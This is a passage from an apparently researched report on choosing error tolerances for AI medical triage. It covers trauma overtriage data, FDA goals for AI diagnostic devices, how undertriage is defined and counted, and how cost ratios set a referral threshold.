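| Paris, 1986 (11 bombings) | 80% | 18% |

Oklahoma City fits the pattern, with the least overtriage and the lowest mortality. Paris is an exception because it had the most overtriage but the second-lowest mortality. This may be because its 268 casualties came from 11 explosions over ten months, so hospitals were less likely to run out of surgeons.

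*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) used a computer simulation to show that more overtriage could raise the death rate among critical patients, lower it or have mixed effects, depending on why overtriage increased. If rescuers send more people to the hospital because they are trying harder to catch every critical injury, some of the extra patients will be critical ones they would otherwise have missed. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to the hospital's capacity mattered more than overtriage. Frykberg and three colleagues published a reply in 2008 with the subtitle "The Evidence Says 'Yes'".

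The straight line probably overstates the effect, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. Overtriage leads to deaths when it uses up capacity that sicker patients need, so the acceptable amount depends on how much capacity is spare. On a quiet day, a hospital could reasonably accept a level of overtriage that would be dangerous an hour after a bombing. Data on deaths can show this harm, but they do not provide a single limit for every day.

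### AI devices: goals agreed before the trial

A regulator must decide whether a device is accurate enough before it goes on sale. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. It examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes and reports whether they have more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Those who do should see an eye specialist.

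*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. The company behind the system funded the trial, and the researchers designed it with advice from the FDA. They set goals of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. For the trial to succeed, the statistical test had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent.

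The gap between the two sensitivity figures depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. If the true sensitivity was 85 percent, the trial needed 149 people with the disease for an 85 percent chance of showing that sensitivity was at least 75 percent. By the same calculation, showing that it was at least 80 percent would have taken about 530. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements".

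IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 81.8 to 91.2), so the trial showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75 percent, but not that it was above 85. Specificity was 90.7 percent.

Missing 25 of 198 people is easier to accept in retinopathy screening than it would be in an emergency department, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and the device caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under immediate threat. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also tells physicians to encourage people with a negative result to take the test again later. Ophthalmologists' own examinations miss cases too, with a sensitivity of between 33 and 73 percent in earlier studies.

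The FDA did not make these goals a general standard. Its rules for this class of device require makers to measure sensitivity and specificity and publish them with confidence intervals, but set no minimum. A competing product, AEYE-DS, had goals of 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity when the FDA cleared it in 2022, according to Innolitics. Whether a device meets such a goal also depends on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a later test in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91 percent under one system for grading retinopathy and 68 percent under another.

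Software that reorders a radiologist's worklist has more uniform goals. In February 2025 the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The goal was 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity, and the software achieved 91.7 and 91.4 percent on 498 scans. Innolitics lists the same goals for a product that the FDA cleared that November to detect free gas in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. Companies may have copied the 80 percent goal from earlier products. They can get this kind of software cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, so they have little reason to propose a different goal.

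An 80 percent goal for both sensitivity and specificity doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error is, or how a missed clot compares with a missed perforation. That matters less for this software because a radiologist still reads every scan. The clearance also allows different levels of caution, as it covers four operating points besides the default. At all four, the lower confidence limits for both measures are above 80 percent. The most sensitive catches 93.4 percent of clots with a specificity of 89.9 percent, and the least sensitive catches 87.1 percent with a specificity of 96.1 percent. The reported predictive values imply that about 26 in 1,000 scans show a clot. At that rate, the most sensitive setting would find between one and two more clots per 1,000 scans than the least sensitive, with about 60 more false alarms.

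All these goals concern accuracy, so a device can meet them without evidence that it improves patient outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found randomised trials for six of them.

Researchers have already applied these numbers to triage. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients, 165 of which physicians judged to describe a hazard. Citing the IDx-DR trial, they set 80 percent as the minimum sensitivity and specificity for a tool to work without a physician. No tool came close to meeting both minimums, and one that met them could still have missed 33 of the 165 hazards, which included heart problems and psychiatric crises. A minimum that is reasonable for a slow eye disease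 may be much too lenient for such emergencies.

### Comparing the methods

The numbers are hard to compare because they are percentages of different groups. The table below applies each one to the 10,000 contacts from earlier, 500 of which are emergencies.

| Number | How it was set | Percentage of whom | Emergencies a service could miss (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma: under 5% undertriage | consensus | people with major trauma | fewer than 25 |
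| Chest pain: about 1% | survey | people sent home | roughly 80 |
| IDx-DR: 85% sensitivity | negotiation with regulator | people with the disease | 75 |
| Image triage: 80% sensitivity | negotiation with regulator | scans with the finding | 100 |

The chest pain limit is among the most lenient, although it sounds the strictest. It would allow more than three times as many missed emergencies as the trauma surgeons' limit.

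Consensus and surveys both rely on clinicians' opinions, but a survey records them better because readers can see who answered and what they were asked. Neither method can show that clinicians are wrong about the consequences of an error, which takes outcome data. Data from the bombings, for example, contradicted the belief that overtriage only wastes money. But deaths in past events do not determine how many unneeded trips are worth one fewer missed emergency.

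Of these methods, negotiation with a regulator gives the least reason to think the limit is right, because the limit was based partly on how large a trial was affordable. But it has the best procedure for applying a limit. The company commits to the number and defines the reference standard before seeing the results, and it must show that a pass is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Someone setting a tolerance for an AI triage assistant could adopt this procedure but choose the number on other grounds, starting with how much worse a missed emergency is than an unneeded referral.

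## Deciding what counts as a triage error

Undertriage is measured as a fraction, so a limit on it is undefined until someone decides which patients to count in the denominator and which of them were emergencies. Trauma centres have published enough data to show how much the undertriage rate depends on these decisions.

### Out of how many?

The American College of Surgeons' 2014 matrix, which surgeons usually call the Cribari matrix, uses these formulas:

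- Undertriage rate = severely injured patients who did not get the full trauma team ÷ all patients who did not get the full team
- Overtriage rate = patients without severe injuries who got the full team ÷ all patients who got the full team

A severe injury here means an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. Davis and colleagues applied the matrix to 7,031 patients who came to a trauma centre in Fresno, California, between 2013 and 2015:

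| | Full team | No full team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 16 or more | 1,026 | 1,256 | 2,282 |
| Score below 16 | 848 | 3,901 | 4,749 |
| Total | 1,874 | 5,157 | 7,031 |

In the matrix, the denominators are column totals, the numbers of patients who did and did not get the full team. Of the 5,157 patients who did not get it, 1,256 had severe injuries, so the undertriage rate was 24 percent. Dividing by the row total instead gives the miss rate, which was 55 percent because 2,282 patients had severe injuries. Another 848 patients got the full team without having severe injuries. They were 45 percent of the patients who got the full team, which is the overtriage rate, but the false-alarm rate was 18 percent because it is a share of all patients without severe injuries.

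Fresno is not unusual. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports undertriage rates of 22 and 64 percent, both calculated from the same 363 undertriaged patients at a trauma centre in Ohio.

The matrix's undertriage rate can rise while hospitals miss fewer severely injured patients. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019) studied five Swedish hospitals that stopped calling a smaller team for many people with minor injuries. Most of those people then no longer appeared in the trauma registry, which shrank the denominator from 1,037 to 551. The number of severely injured patients without the full team fell from 50 to 39, yet the matrix rate rose from 4.8 to 7.1 percent, above the surgeons' 5 percent limit. The miss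 rate, which is the share of severely injured patients who did not get the full team, fell from 54 to 49 percent. Neither rate's change was statistically significant. But under the old criteria, these hospitals met the surgeons' limit while missing more than half of their severely injured patients.

An AI company could meet the limit even more easily. Suppose a buyer requires undertriage of no more than 5 percent, and the company takes this to mean the false omission rate. A system that refers none of the 10,000 contacts would miss all 500 emergencies and still pass, because its false omission rate would be exactly 5 percent. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health caught in the Mount Sinai test at 48 percent, and its false-alarm rate at about 10 percent. At those rates, it would miss 260 of the 500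 emergencies and have a false omission rate of about 3 percent.

The false omission rate also falls when more healthy people use the service. If another 10,000 people ask the middle-threshold system about diets and insurance, and it sends none of them to urgent care, its false omission rate drops from 0.65 to 0.28 percent. It still misses 50 emergencies, and its miss rate stays at 10 percent. The false-alarm rate falls by about half too, so a buyer also has to say which conversations count.

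Dunham and colleagues argue that the miss rate shouldn't pool all severely injured patients, because those who don't get a trauma team differ so much from those who do. Their objection is reasonable, but it applies to using the injury score to decide who needed the team. Dividing by a larger number makes the rate look better without fixing that problem.

The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) offers hospitals another way to calculate the undertriage rate. They take the patients who met the hospital's own criteria for calling the trauma team and find the share for whom nobody called it. This checks whether staff followed the criteria, but not whether the criteria identify the right patients. In Fresno, staff followed the criteria 99 percent of the time. An AI company measures the same kind of thing when it reports how often its assistant follows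 its own protocol.

A specification for an AI triage assistant should limit the miss rate. It should also limit the false-alarm rate, because otherwise a system could avoid every miss by sending everyone to hospital. The false omission rate is still worth publishing so that people know how much risk remains when the assistant advises them to stay at home.

### Why hindsight misleads

Triage in Fresno missed 55 percent of severely injured patients, but those patients mostly did well. About 5 percent of them died, compared with 32 percent of the severely injured patients who got the full team. The typical patient without the full team had a perfect score for consciousness on arrival. Of these patients, 58 needed abdominal surgery and 14 had it late, but Davis and colleagues judged only three of those delays unjustified.

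Thirteen percent of the "overtriaged" patients died, and 100 of the 112 who died had arrived dead or dying. Staff often had no time to find all of these patients' injuries, which probably kept their scores low. Calling the full team for someone in cardiac arrest therefore counted as an error under the matrix.

Both results occur because the Injury Severity Score grades damage to the body, which is only loosely related to whether a patient needs a surgeon waiting on arrival. Two grade 3 injuries in different body regions give a score of 18, even if the patient is stable and talking. In a Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 21 of the 102 patients counted as overtriaged needed an emergency intervention.

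The low mortality in Fresno doesn't prove that the smaller response was harmless, because those patients were less ill to begin with. The registry also recorded only the highest level of response each patient received, so if staff underestimated a patient's needs and called the full team later, the matrix counted the decision as correct.

Even a perfect measure of need would not show whether a triage decision was reasonable at the time. Relias Media's *Tracking Undertriage Can Help Prevent Medical Errors* describes a study by Berkowitz and colleagues of emergency patients who were admitted to the hospital after nurses rated them as low urgency. Reviewers examined 267 of these cases and judged that 127 should have been given a different level, based on what the nurse could have known. In the other 140, the patient may have got worse later, or the signs may not have been there yet. Nurses could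 have caught these cases only by being more cautious with everyone who looked similar.

### Judging by treatment instead

Trauma researchers have tried to replace the injury score with a measure called Need for Trauma Intervention. *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma* defines a patient as having needed the full team if any of six things happened: a transfusion of red blood cells within 4 hours, surgery within 90 minutes, a procedure guided by live imaging within 90 minutes, a ventilator within 3 days, at least 3 days in intensive care, or death within 60 hours. A patient who dies after arriving in cardiac arrest now counts as having needed the team.

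The Standardized Triage Assessment Tool, or STAT, combines this measure with the injury score. *Impact of nonphysician, technology-guided alert level selection* (Harrigan, Boremski and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which a patient without the full team was undertriaged only if they had a high injury score and needed one of the interventions. A patient with the full team was overtriaged only if they had a low score and needed none. Since a case must meet both criteria to count as an error, neither rate can be higher than under the matrix.

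*Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2* (Roden-Foreman, Rapier and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on 97,282 visits to 38 American trauma centres. Switching from the matrix to STAT lowered measured undertriage from 17.2 to 3.6 percent and overtriage from 53.5 to 30.8 percent. With the same patients and the same care, the centres as a group failed both of the College's 2014 limits under the matrix and met both under STAT.

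The errors STAT identified were more strongly associated with complications and longer stays than those the matrix identified, which suggests that STAT excludes many harmless cases. But nobody derived the 5 percent limit for STAT, so meeting the limit by using STAT to count errors tells us little.

The same method name can also mean different things in different studies. *Redefining the Trauma Triage Matrix* (2020) compared four definitions using 73,818 patients in Michigan's trauma registry. In that comparison, STAT gave the *highest* undertriage rate, 22.3 percent against 14.3 percent for the matrix. About 20 percent of the patients met the matrix's definition of major trauma, 21 percent needed an intervention, and 30 percent met STAT's definition. STAT must therefore have counted patients who met either of the first two tests. A fourth definition, the need for an emergency intervention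 within six hours, gave an undertriage rate of 6.5 percent.

Researchers still disagree about whether to narrow or widen the definition of major trauma. *A New Definition of Major Trauma* (Fakhry, Scott and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting anyone with a high injury score or an urgent intervention. Among 2.7 million patients, this definition raised the share with major trauma from 17.5 to 22 percent and included up to 26 percent more of the deaths than either criterion alone.

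Treatment is also an imperfect guide to need, because it depends on what doctors noticed. If everyone misses a patient's internal bleeding and he survives without a transfusion or an operation, his record will look like that of a patient who never needed the team.

### Reference standards for an AI assistant

Studies of AI triage have the same problems. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of such tools with real patients and found four, all of older rule-based software. Two compared the tool's decisions with a triage nurse's, one with physicians', and one with whether people went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Reported undertriage ranged from 2 to 17 percent, but the study with the lowest figure counted only missed cases that could have led to harm.

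*Agreement with existing triage*, by a nurse or an algorithm, is the easiest standard to apply, but an assistant can score well on it by copying mistakes. An assistant that agreed perfectly with the California nurses whom Sax and colleagues studied would have missed 34 percent of the patients who needed critical treatment. An existing algorithm also has its own level of caution, which the buyer would adopt without choosing it. For example, the British cancer helpline tool in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* automatically gives some complaints its most urgent rating.

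*Later outcomes* are closest to what we care about, but they also depend on what people do and how they are treated. In the 48-hour study, 53 percent of the people whom the tool rated as emergencies never went to an emergency department. Some probably didn't need to, while others may have ignored the advice or worried about the bill. Deaths, emergency operations and admissions to intensive care are more reliable signs of an emergency than visits are. Even these can mislead, because an assistant that sends someone to hospital early may prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right.

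*Guideline labels* let outsiders check the reasoning. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the Mount Sinai test, supported its labels with 85 citations to guidelines. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is by definition an emergency, so advice to wait is wrong even if the patient seems fairly well. But guidelines often start from a diagnosis, and someone typing at home usually knows only their symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore also had three physicians assign the levels independently.

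*Physician panels* can judge a triage decision on the information available at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians read what the patient had told the triage nurse, along with the vital signs. They did not see the nurse's decision, the AI's output or what happened to the patient. This is the fairest test of a triage decision, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which chooses its own questions. If the chatbot never asks whether chest pain spreads to the arm, a panel that reads only the transcript may find its advice sensible. The panel should also note any important question the chatbot failed to ask.

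A buyer should have an expert panel count the assistant's errors, then check the panel's judgments against patient outcomes. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, compared an AI system with both expert consensus and how severe the cases turned out to be. If the panel approves of an assistant's advice but many of the people the assistant told to wait end up in intensive care, either the panel is too lenient or the assistant isn't collecting enough information.

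### When the physicians disagree

The three physicians in the study of emergency department triage initially disagreed on 155 of 657 cases, or 24 percent. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, found even more disagreement. They had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, and classed 217 as ambiguous. Another physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median answer on only six.

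We may learn little about a system's competence from a low score on cases where the experts who wrote the labels disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that independent experts also score worse on these cases.

Researchers often leave ambiguous cases out of the main result, as in the ChatGPT Health test. This makes sense for measuring medical knowledge, but ambiguous cases best show how cautious a system is, because their correct triage level is the least certain.

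A label set by majority vote also depends on how cautious the physicians on the panel are. Five physicians might all think that a patient has a 4 percent chance of a heart attack and still split three to two, because they differ on whether 4 percent justifies a trip to hospital. A buyer can reduce this problem by applying the tolerance only to cases where the physicians nearly all agree. For the rest, the buyer can compare the share of cases that the assistant sends to urgent care with the share of physicians who would have done so.

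### How far off, and in what words

Most triage scales have more than two levels, which gives companies more ways to report the same results. One of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed tested a Finnish symptom checker on 877 patients. The checker matched the nurse's level in 54 percent of cases and assigned a less urgent one in 17 percent, or 151 people. Yet its "safe triage" rate was 97.6 percent, because only 21 of those errors counted as unsafe. The researchers reviewed the 21 cases and found no harm to patients, so that figure may describe the tool fairly. But a buyer who saw only the safe triage rate would not know that the tool's sensitivity was 63 percent.

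The number of levels an error is off by doesn't show how serious it is. Linzmayer and colleagues found that most errors by AI models were off by one level. On their scale, that includes telling someone with early respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, as well as telling someone with a mild cold to book an appointment in the next few weeks. Their undertriage rate gives the levels equal weight and divides by all the clear cases, including the least urgent ones, which no system can undertriage.

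Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89 percent accuracy on 50 cases, half of which needed emergency care. A system that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

One alternative to counting levels is to give each error its own penalty. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian clinics, has three levels: refer now, refer today and treat here. In its most cautious scenario, treating an emergency at the clinic has a penalty of 50. In a scenario where hospitals are nearly full, immediately referring someone the clinic could have treated has a penalty of 8. This approach is more precise, but it requires a judgement about every pair of levels. For a first specification, it is simpler to set tolerances at the boundary of emergency care and review larger misses individually.

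Finally, someone has to decide what the assistant advised. Chatbots often begin with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and list the signs of an emergency further down. Two *AcuityBench* researchers used the same written rules to label the level of urgency in 132 chatbot responses, and they agreed on only 73 percent of them.

### A definition to put in a contract

A buyer could write the following, with X and Y as the tolerances:

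- We count every conversation in which someone describes a current symptom, whether their own or another person's.
- Five emergency physicians judge each sampled case separately. They see the conversation and any connected medical records, but not the assistant's advice or the outcome.
- A case is an emergency if at least four of the five would send the person to emergency care immediately. It is a non-emergency if no more than one would. It is also an emergency if the assistant failed to ask a question whose answer would have revealed one.
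- The assistant's advice is the first course of action it recommends. "Go to hospital if it gets worse" does not count as sending someone to hospital.
- A missed emergency is an emergency for which the assistant advised anything less than immediate emergency care. Missed emergencies must not exceed X percent of all emergencies.
- A false alarm is a non-emergency that the assistant sent to emergency care. False alarms must not exceed Y percent of all non-emergencies.
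- For cases on which two or three physicians would send the person, the seller reports how many the assistant sent.
- Physicians review every emergency in which the assistant advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment. They also review every known death, emergency operation or admission to intensive care within three days of advice to wait.

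## Choosing the caution level: relative harms, thresholds and whose values count

A buyer who writes "X percent of emergencies missed" and "Y percent false alarms" into a contract still has to choose X and Y. They can't be chosen separately, because a given system lowers one only by raising the other. The right balance depends on the harm ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

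### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a woman describes chest pain, and an assistant estimates her chance of an emergency at p. Let the harm of an unnecessary trip be 1 and the harm of a missed emergency be R. If the assistant tells her to stay at home, the expected harm is p × R. If it sends her to hospital, the expected harm is 1 − p, because the trip is unnecessary only if she has no emergency. Sending her is better when pR is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

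p > 1 / (1 + R)

If missing an emergency is 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the assistant should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The threshold falls to about 2 percent if missing an emergency is 50 times as harmful, and rises to 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful.

In medicine, this way of thinking comes largely from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A physician who suspects a disease can do nothing, order a test, or treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the physician should do nothing. Above the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing, and between the two a test is worthwhile. For the simpler choice between treating and not treating, Liu, Ding and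 colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the threshold as harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where harm is the harm of treating someone without the disease and benefit is the benefit of treating someone who has it. This equals 1/(1 + R), where R is benefit ÷ harm.

The middle zone matters for a chatbot because it can ask another question before giving advice. Suppose the cost ratio is 10 and a man has a 6 percent chance of an emergency, so based on what the chatbot knows so far, he should stay at home. The chatbot could ask whether his pain spreads to his arm. If a yes would raise his chance to 15 percent, the question is worth asking. If a yes would raise it only to 8 percent, the advice will be the same whatever he answers.

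### The threshold for pulmonary embolism

Emergency physicians use such a threshold for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They can start with a blood test called D-dimer, but a positive result commits them to a CT scan. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, the protocol for a randomised trial, gives a testing threshold of 1.8 percent, which researchers calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's method. Below that probability, the harm from scans outweighs the benefit of finding the few clots. This threshold implies that the benefit of testing someone who has a clot is about 55 times the harm of testing someone who doesn't.

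Physicians also need a way to tell who is below the threshold. In 2004 Kline and colleagues derived a rule with eight criteria, including an age under 50, a pulse under 100 and no recent surgery. If a patient already at low risk meets all eight, the physician can skip the test. Among such patients, 1.4 percent had a clot. That is below the 1.8 percent threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 3 percent, so the true rate could have been above it.

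The threshold applies to the patient's probability after all the evidence is considered, and a reassuring result may not lower that probability enough. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* describes 16 high-risk patients whose scan and D-dimer were both negative. Two of them (12.5 percent) still had a clot, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.2 percent, exceeds the testing threshold. A chatbot can likewise miss a serious condition if it relies on one reassuring answer from someone with several warning signs.

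The result also depends on which harms the calculation includes. *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (Lessler, Isserman and colleagues, 2010) used a decision model to test whether adding factors missing from the original method would give a better threshold.

A very rough calculation for general triage could start from two figures in American research. Three emergency departments took in an average of $1,698 per visit, and trauma researchers set $100,000 as the most worth paying for a year of healthy life. By these figures, an unnecessary visit is as bad as losing about six days of healthy life. If a missed emergency takes one healthy year from the patient on average, it is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If it takes a tenth of a year, it is about 6 times as bad. Counting the patient's lost night and the delay to other patients would lower both ratios.

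The gap between 6 and 59 also shows that using one ratio for every emergency is crude. A missed kidney stone means a day of terrible pain, while a missed case of meningitis can mean death. An assistant that can tell which emergency is more likely should refer patients for suspected meningitis at a much lower probability than for a suspected kidney stone.

### Two settings of one system

Consider again 10,000 contacts, 500 of them emergencies, but with a more accurate system whose AUROC is about 0.96. The buyer can choose between two points on its ROC curve:

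| Operating point | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 25 | 1,900 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 100 | 475 |

Point A catches 75 more emergencies than point B but adds 1,425 unnecessary referrals, or 19 for each extra emergency caught. So A is better only if a missed emergency is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should prefer B, even though B misses one emergency in five.

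Now suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 contacts are emergencies. Point A misses 50 and makes 1,800 unnecessary referrals, while B misses 200 and makes 450. A now makes only 9 more unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency it catches, so it is better at any ratio above 9. Because the better setting may change even when the software and its error rates stay the same, a developer can't choose the right operating point without knowing who will use the product.

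According to Liu and colleagues, the best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against an emergency divided by how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If a missed emergency is 19 times worse and the odds are 19 to 1 against, the slope should be 1. On a smooth curve through A and B, that point lies between them, with about 53 missed emergencies and 1,015 unnecessary referrals. Using that setting would cause about 15 percent less harm than using A or B, so a buyer should ask for the whole curve before accepting a choice of two settings.

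The right caution level depends on how common emergencies are, as well as on how bad each kind of error is. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare two tuberculosis tests. One wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people and misses 10 percent of sick ones, and the other has those rates reversed. They write that if leaving a sick patient untreated is worse than treating a healthy one, we should choose the test that misses fewer sick people. But if 100 people in 10,000 have tuberculosis, that test finds 9 more of them and wrongly flags 891 more healthy people. It is the better choice only if leaving a sick patient untreated is more than 99 times as bad as treating a healthy one.

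*Net benefit*, a measure associated with the biostatistician Andrew Vickers, puts both errors on one scale. It divides the unnecessary referrals by the cost ratio, subtracts the result from the number of emergencies caught, and divides by the number of contacts. The table leaves out the last step, so each figure is per 10,000 contacts:

| Cost ratio | Point A | Point B | Send everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
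| 5 | 95 | 305 | −1,400 |
| 10 | 285 | 353 | −450 |
| 19 | 375 | 375 | 0 |
| 50 | 437 | 391 | 310 |
| 100 | 456 | 395 | 405 |

At a ratio of 10, running the system at A is as good as catching 285 emergencies with no false alarms. Sending nobody to hospital always scores zero. At a ratio of 100, B scores lower than sending everyone, which requires no software. Buyers can use net benefit to check that a product beats both of these policies at their own ratio. They can't use AUROC for this check because it is 0.96 in every row.

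### When two limits rule out every setting

Some buyers may prefer to borrow the trauma surgeons' 2014 limits of 5 percent undertriage and 35 percent overtriage. A contract with these limits would allow the system to miss 5 percent of emergencies and would allow 35 percent of its referrals to be unnecessary. The system would then have to catch 475 of the 500 emergencies with no more than about 256 unnecessary referrals. At 95 percent sensitivity, this system makes 1,900 unnecessary referrals. To meet the 35 percent limit, it would have to miss about 170 emergencies. With an ROC curve of the same shape, meeting both limits would take an AUROC of about 0.994.

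If the 35 percent is a share of non-emergencies, the contract allows 3,325 unnecessary referrals and point A passes easily. Point A would also pass under the stricter reading at a trauma centre like the one in Fresno, where about a third of patients had severe injuries, because only about 30 percent of referrals there would be unnecessary. A limit on the share of unnecessary referrals that is reasonable where emergencies are common can therefore be impossible to meet where they are rare.

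### A limit on misses, a cost ratio or a capacity

*A limit on misses* is the easiest rule to explain and audit, but it ignores how many unnecessary referrals are made for each extra emergency caught. Suppose a general chatbot has 10,000 contacts and only 50 are emergencies. To miss no more than 5 percent of them, the system must still run at point A. Compared with B, it catches seven or eight more emergencies and makes about 1,490 more unnecessary referrals, or 199 for each extra emergency caught. Preferring A to B now implies that a missed emergency is at least 199 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, instead of 19 times, although a missed emergency is no worse than before. A limit on misses works best when the share of emergencies is known and stable, and when the public needs a number it can check.

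*A cost ratio* gives two people with the same risk the same advice, whoever else uses the service. It suits a buyer whose services see different mixes of patients. But the people who choose a ratio may be surprised by the miss rate it produces. With a ratio of 19 and 50 emergencies in 10,000 contacts, the best point on the curve misses about 19 of the 50 and makes about 140 unnecessary referrals. Many buyers would reject a miss rate of 38 percent. They might then decide that the ratio of 19 was too low, or accept the 38 percent after all once they saw how many unnecessary referrals a lower miss rate would require.

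Using a ratio of harms to set the threshold also requires well-calibrated probabilities. If a system estimates a 2 percent chance of an emergency for people who have emergencies 6 percent of the time, it will refer too few of them. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A buyer can work around this by finding the threshold that does the least harm on a sample of local cases that physicians have reviewed.

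*A capacity limit* makes sense when the number of places is fixed in the short run, as after a bombing or at a remote clinic with one ambulance. If hospitals can take only 600 referrals from the 10,000 contacts, the system should send the 600 people at highest risk, which on this curve would catch about 353 emergencies and miss 147. The lowest-risk person it sends has about a 23 percent chance of an emergency, so the limit has the same effect as a cost ratio of just over 3. Managers should publish that figure, because a capacity limit can otherwise hide the risk to people who are turned away. If the hospital could open more beds, managers may find that the harm from the limit outweighs the cost of the beds.

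For most buyers, the sensible order is to start by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency, work out the error rates that ratio produces on their own patients, and reconsider the ratio if those rates look wrong. They can then write the rates into the contract as X and Y. Auditors can count missed emergencies and false alarms but can't observe the ratio directly.

### Whose cost ratio?

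Yamin and colleagues point out that no single trade-off is right for everyone. A parent worried about a child late at night could reasonably want a different trade-off from a busy city hospital, an isolated clinic or a public insurer, because each bears different harms.

A missed emergency harms mainly the patient, while an unnecessary trip also harms other patients waiting for care. A well-insured patient who thinks only of himself will therefore accept more unnecessary trips to avoid one missed emergency than he would if he were one of those waiting. An uninsured patient may accept far fewer, but that may reflect what she can afford rather than how much she minds the danger.

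Fear of lawsuits gives physicians their own reason to be cautious. Kline and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of PERC*, cite several reports that physicians increasingly worry about malpractice claims for failing to test for pulmonary embolism. That worry, along with easier access to scans, may have increased testing among patients at very low risk. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* also cites legal pressure in the United States, where physicians test some patients they are convinced have no clot. This testing protects physicians from lawsuits but exposes patients to radiation that may slightly raise their risk of cancer.

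This evidence shows that physicians respond to a harm their patients don't share, which is a reason for caution about limits that only clinicians set, such as the 1 percent from the chest pain survey. It doesn't show what ratio patients would choose, and some might want the scan too.

Hospitals and payers have mixed incentives. A hospital paid per visit loses little from overtriage when it has empty beds, but has good reason to discourage it when it is overcrowded. A payer saves money when someone stays at home, unless that person later needs intensive care.

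Developers also have incentives both to raise and to lower the caution level. A death after advice to wait could lead to a lawsuit and news coverage, whereas nobody is likely to trace a crowded waiting room to a chatbot. But people may stop using an assistant that sends them to hospital for every headache. Developers can also escape some of the blame without changing the caution level by telling users to check everything with a professional.

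Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case in which a developer chose to avoid false alarms and someone else took the blame. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had replaced an automatic braking system with one that delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. Federal investigators found that the probable cause was the test driver being distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. A user who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home could likewise be formally responsible for a decision based on a trade-off that someone else made.

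No single party should set the ratio. Patients are best placed to judge the harms to themselves, and hospitals can see how much an extra arrival delays everyone else. Fear of lawsuits shouldn't count, because it makes neither error worse for a patient. One practical approach is to ask a panel of patients and clinicians whether they would accept 1,425 more unnecessary referrals to catch 75 more emergencies, which is easier than asking them to name a ratio. The organisers should also vary the wording, since Clatterbuck and colleagues report that measurements of people's attitudes to risk are often inconsistent across methods and contexts.

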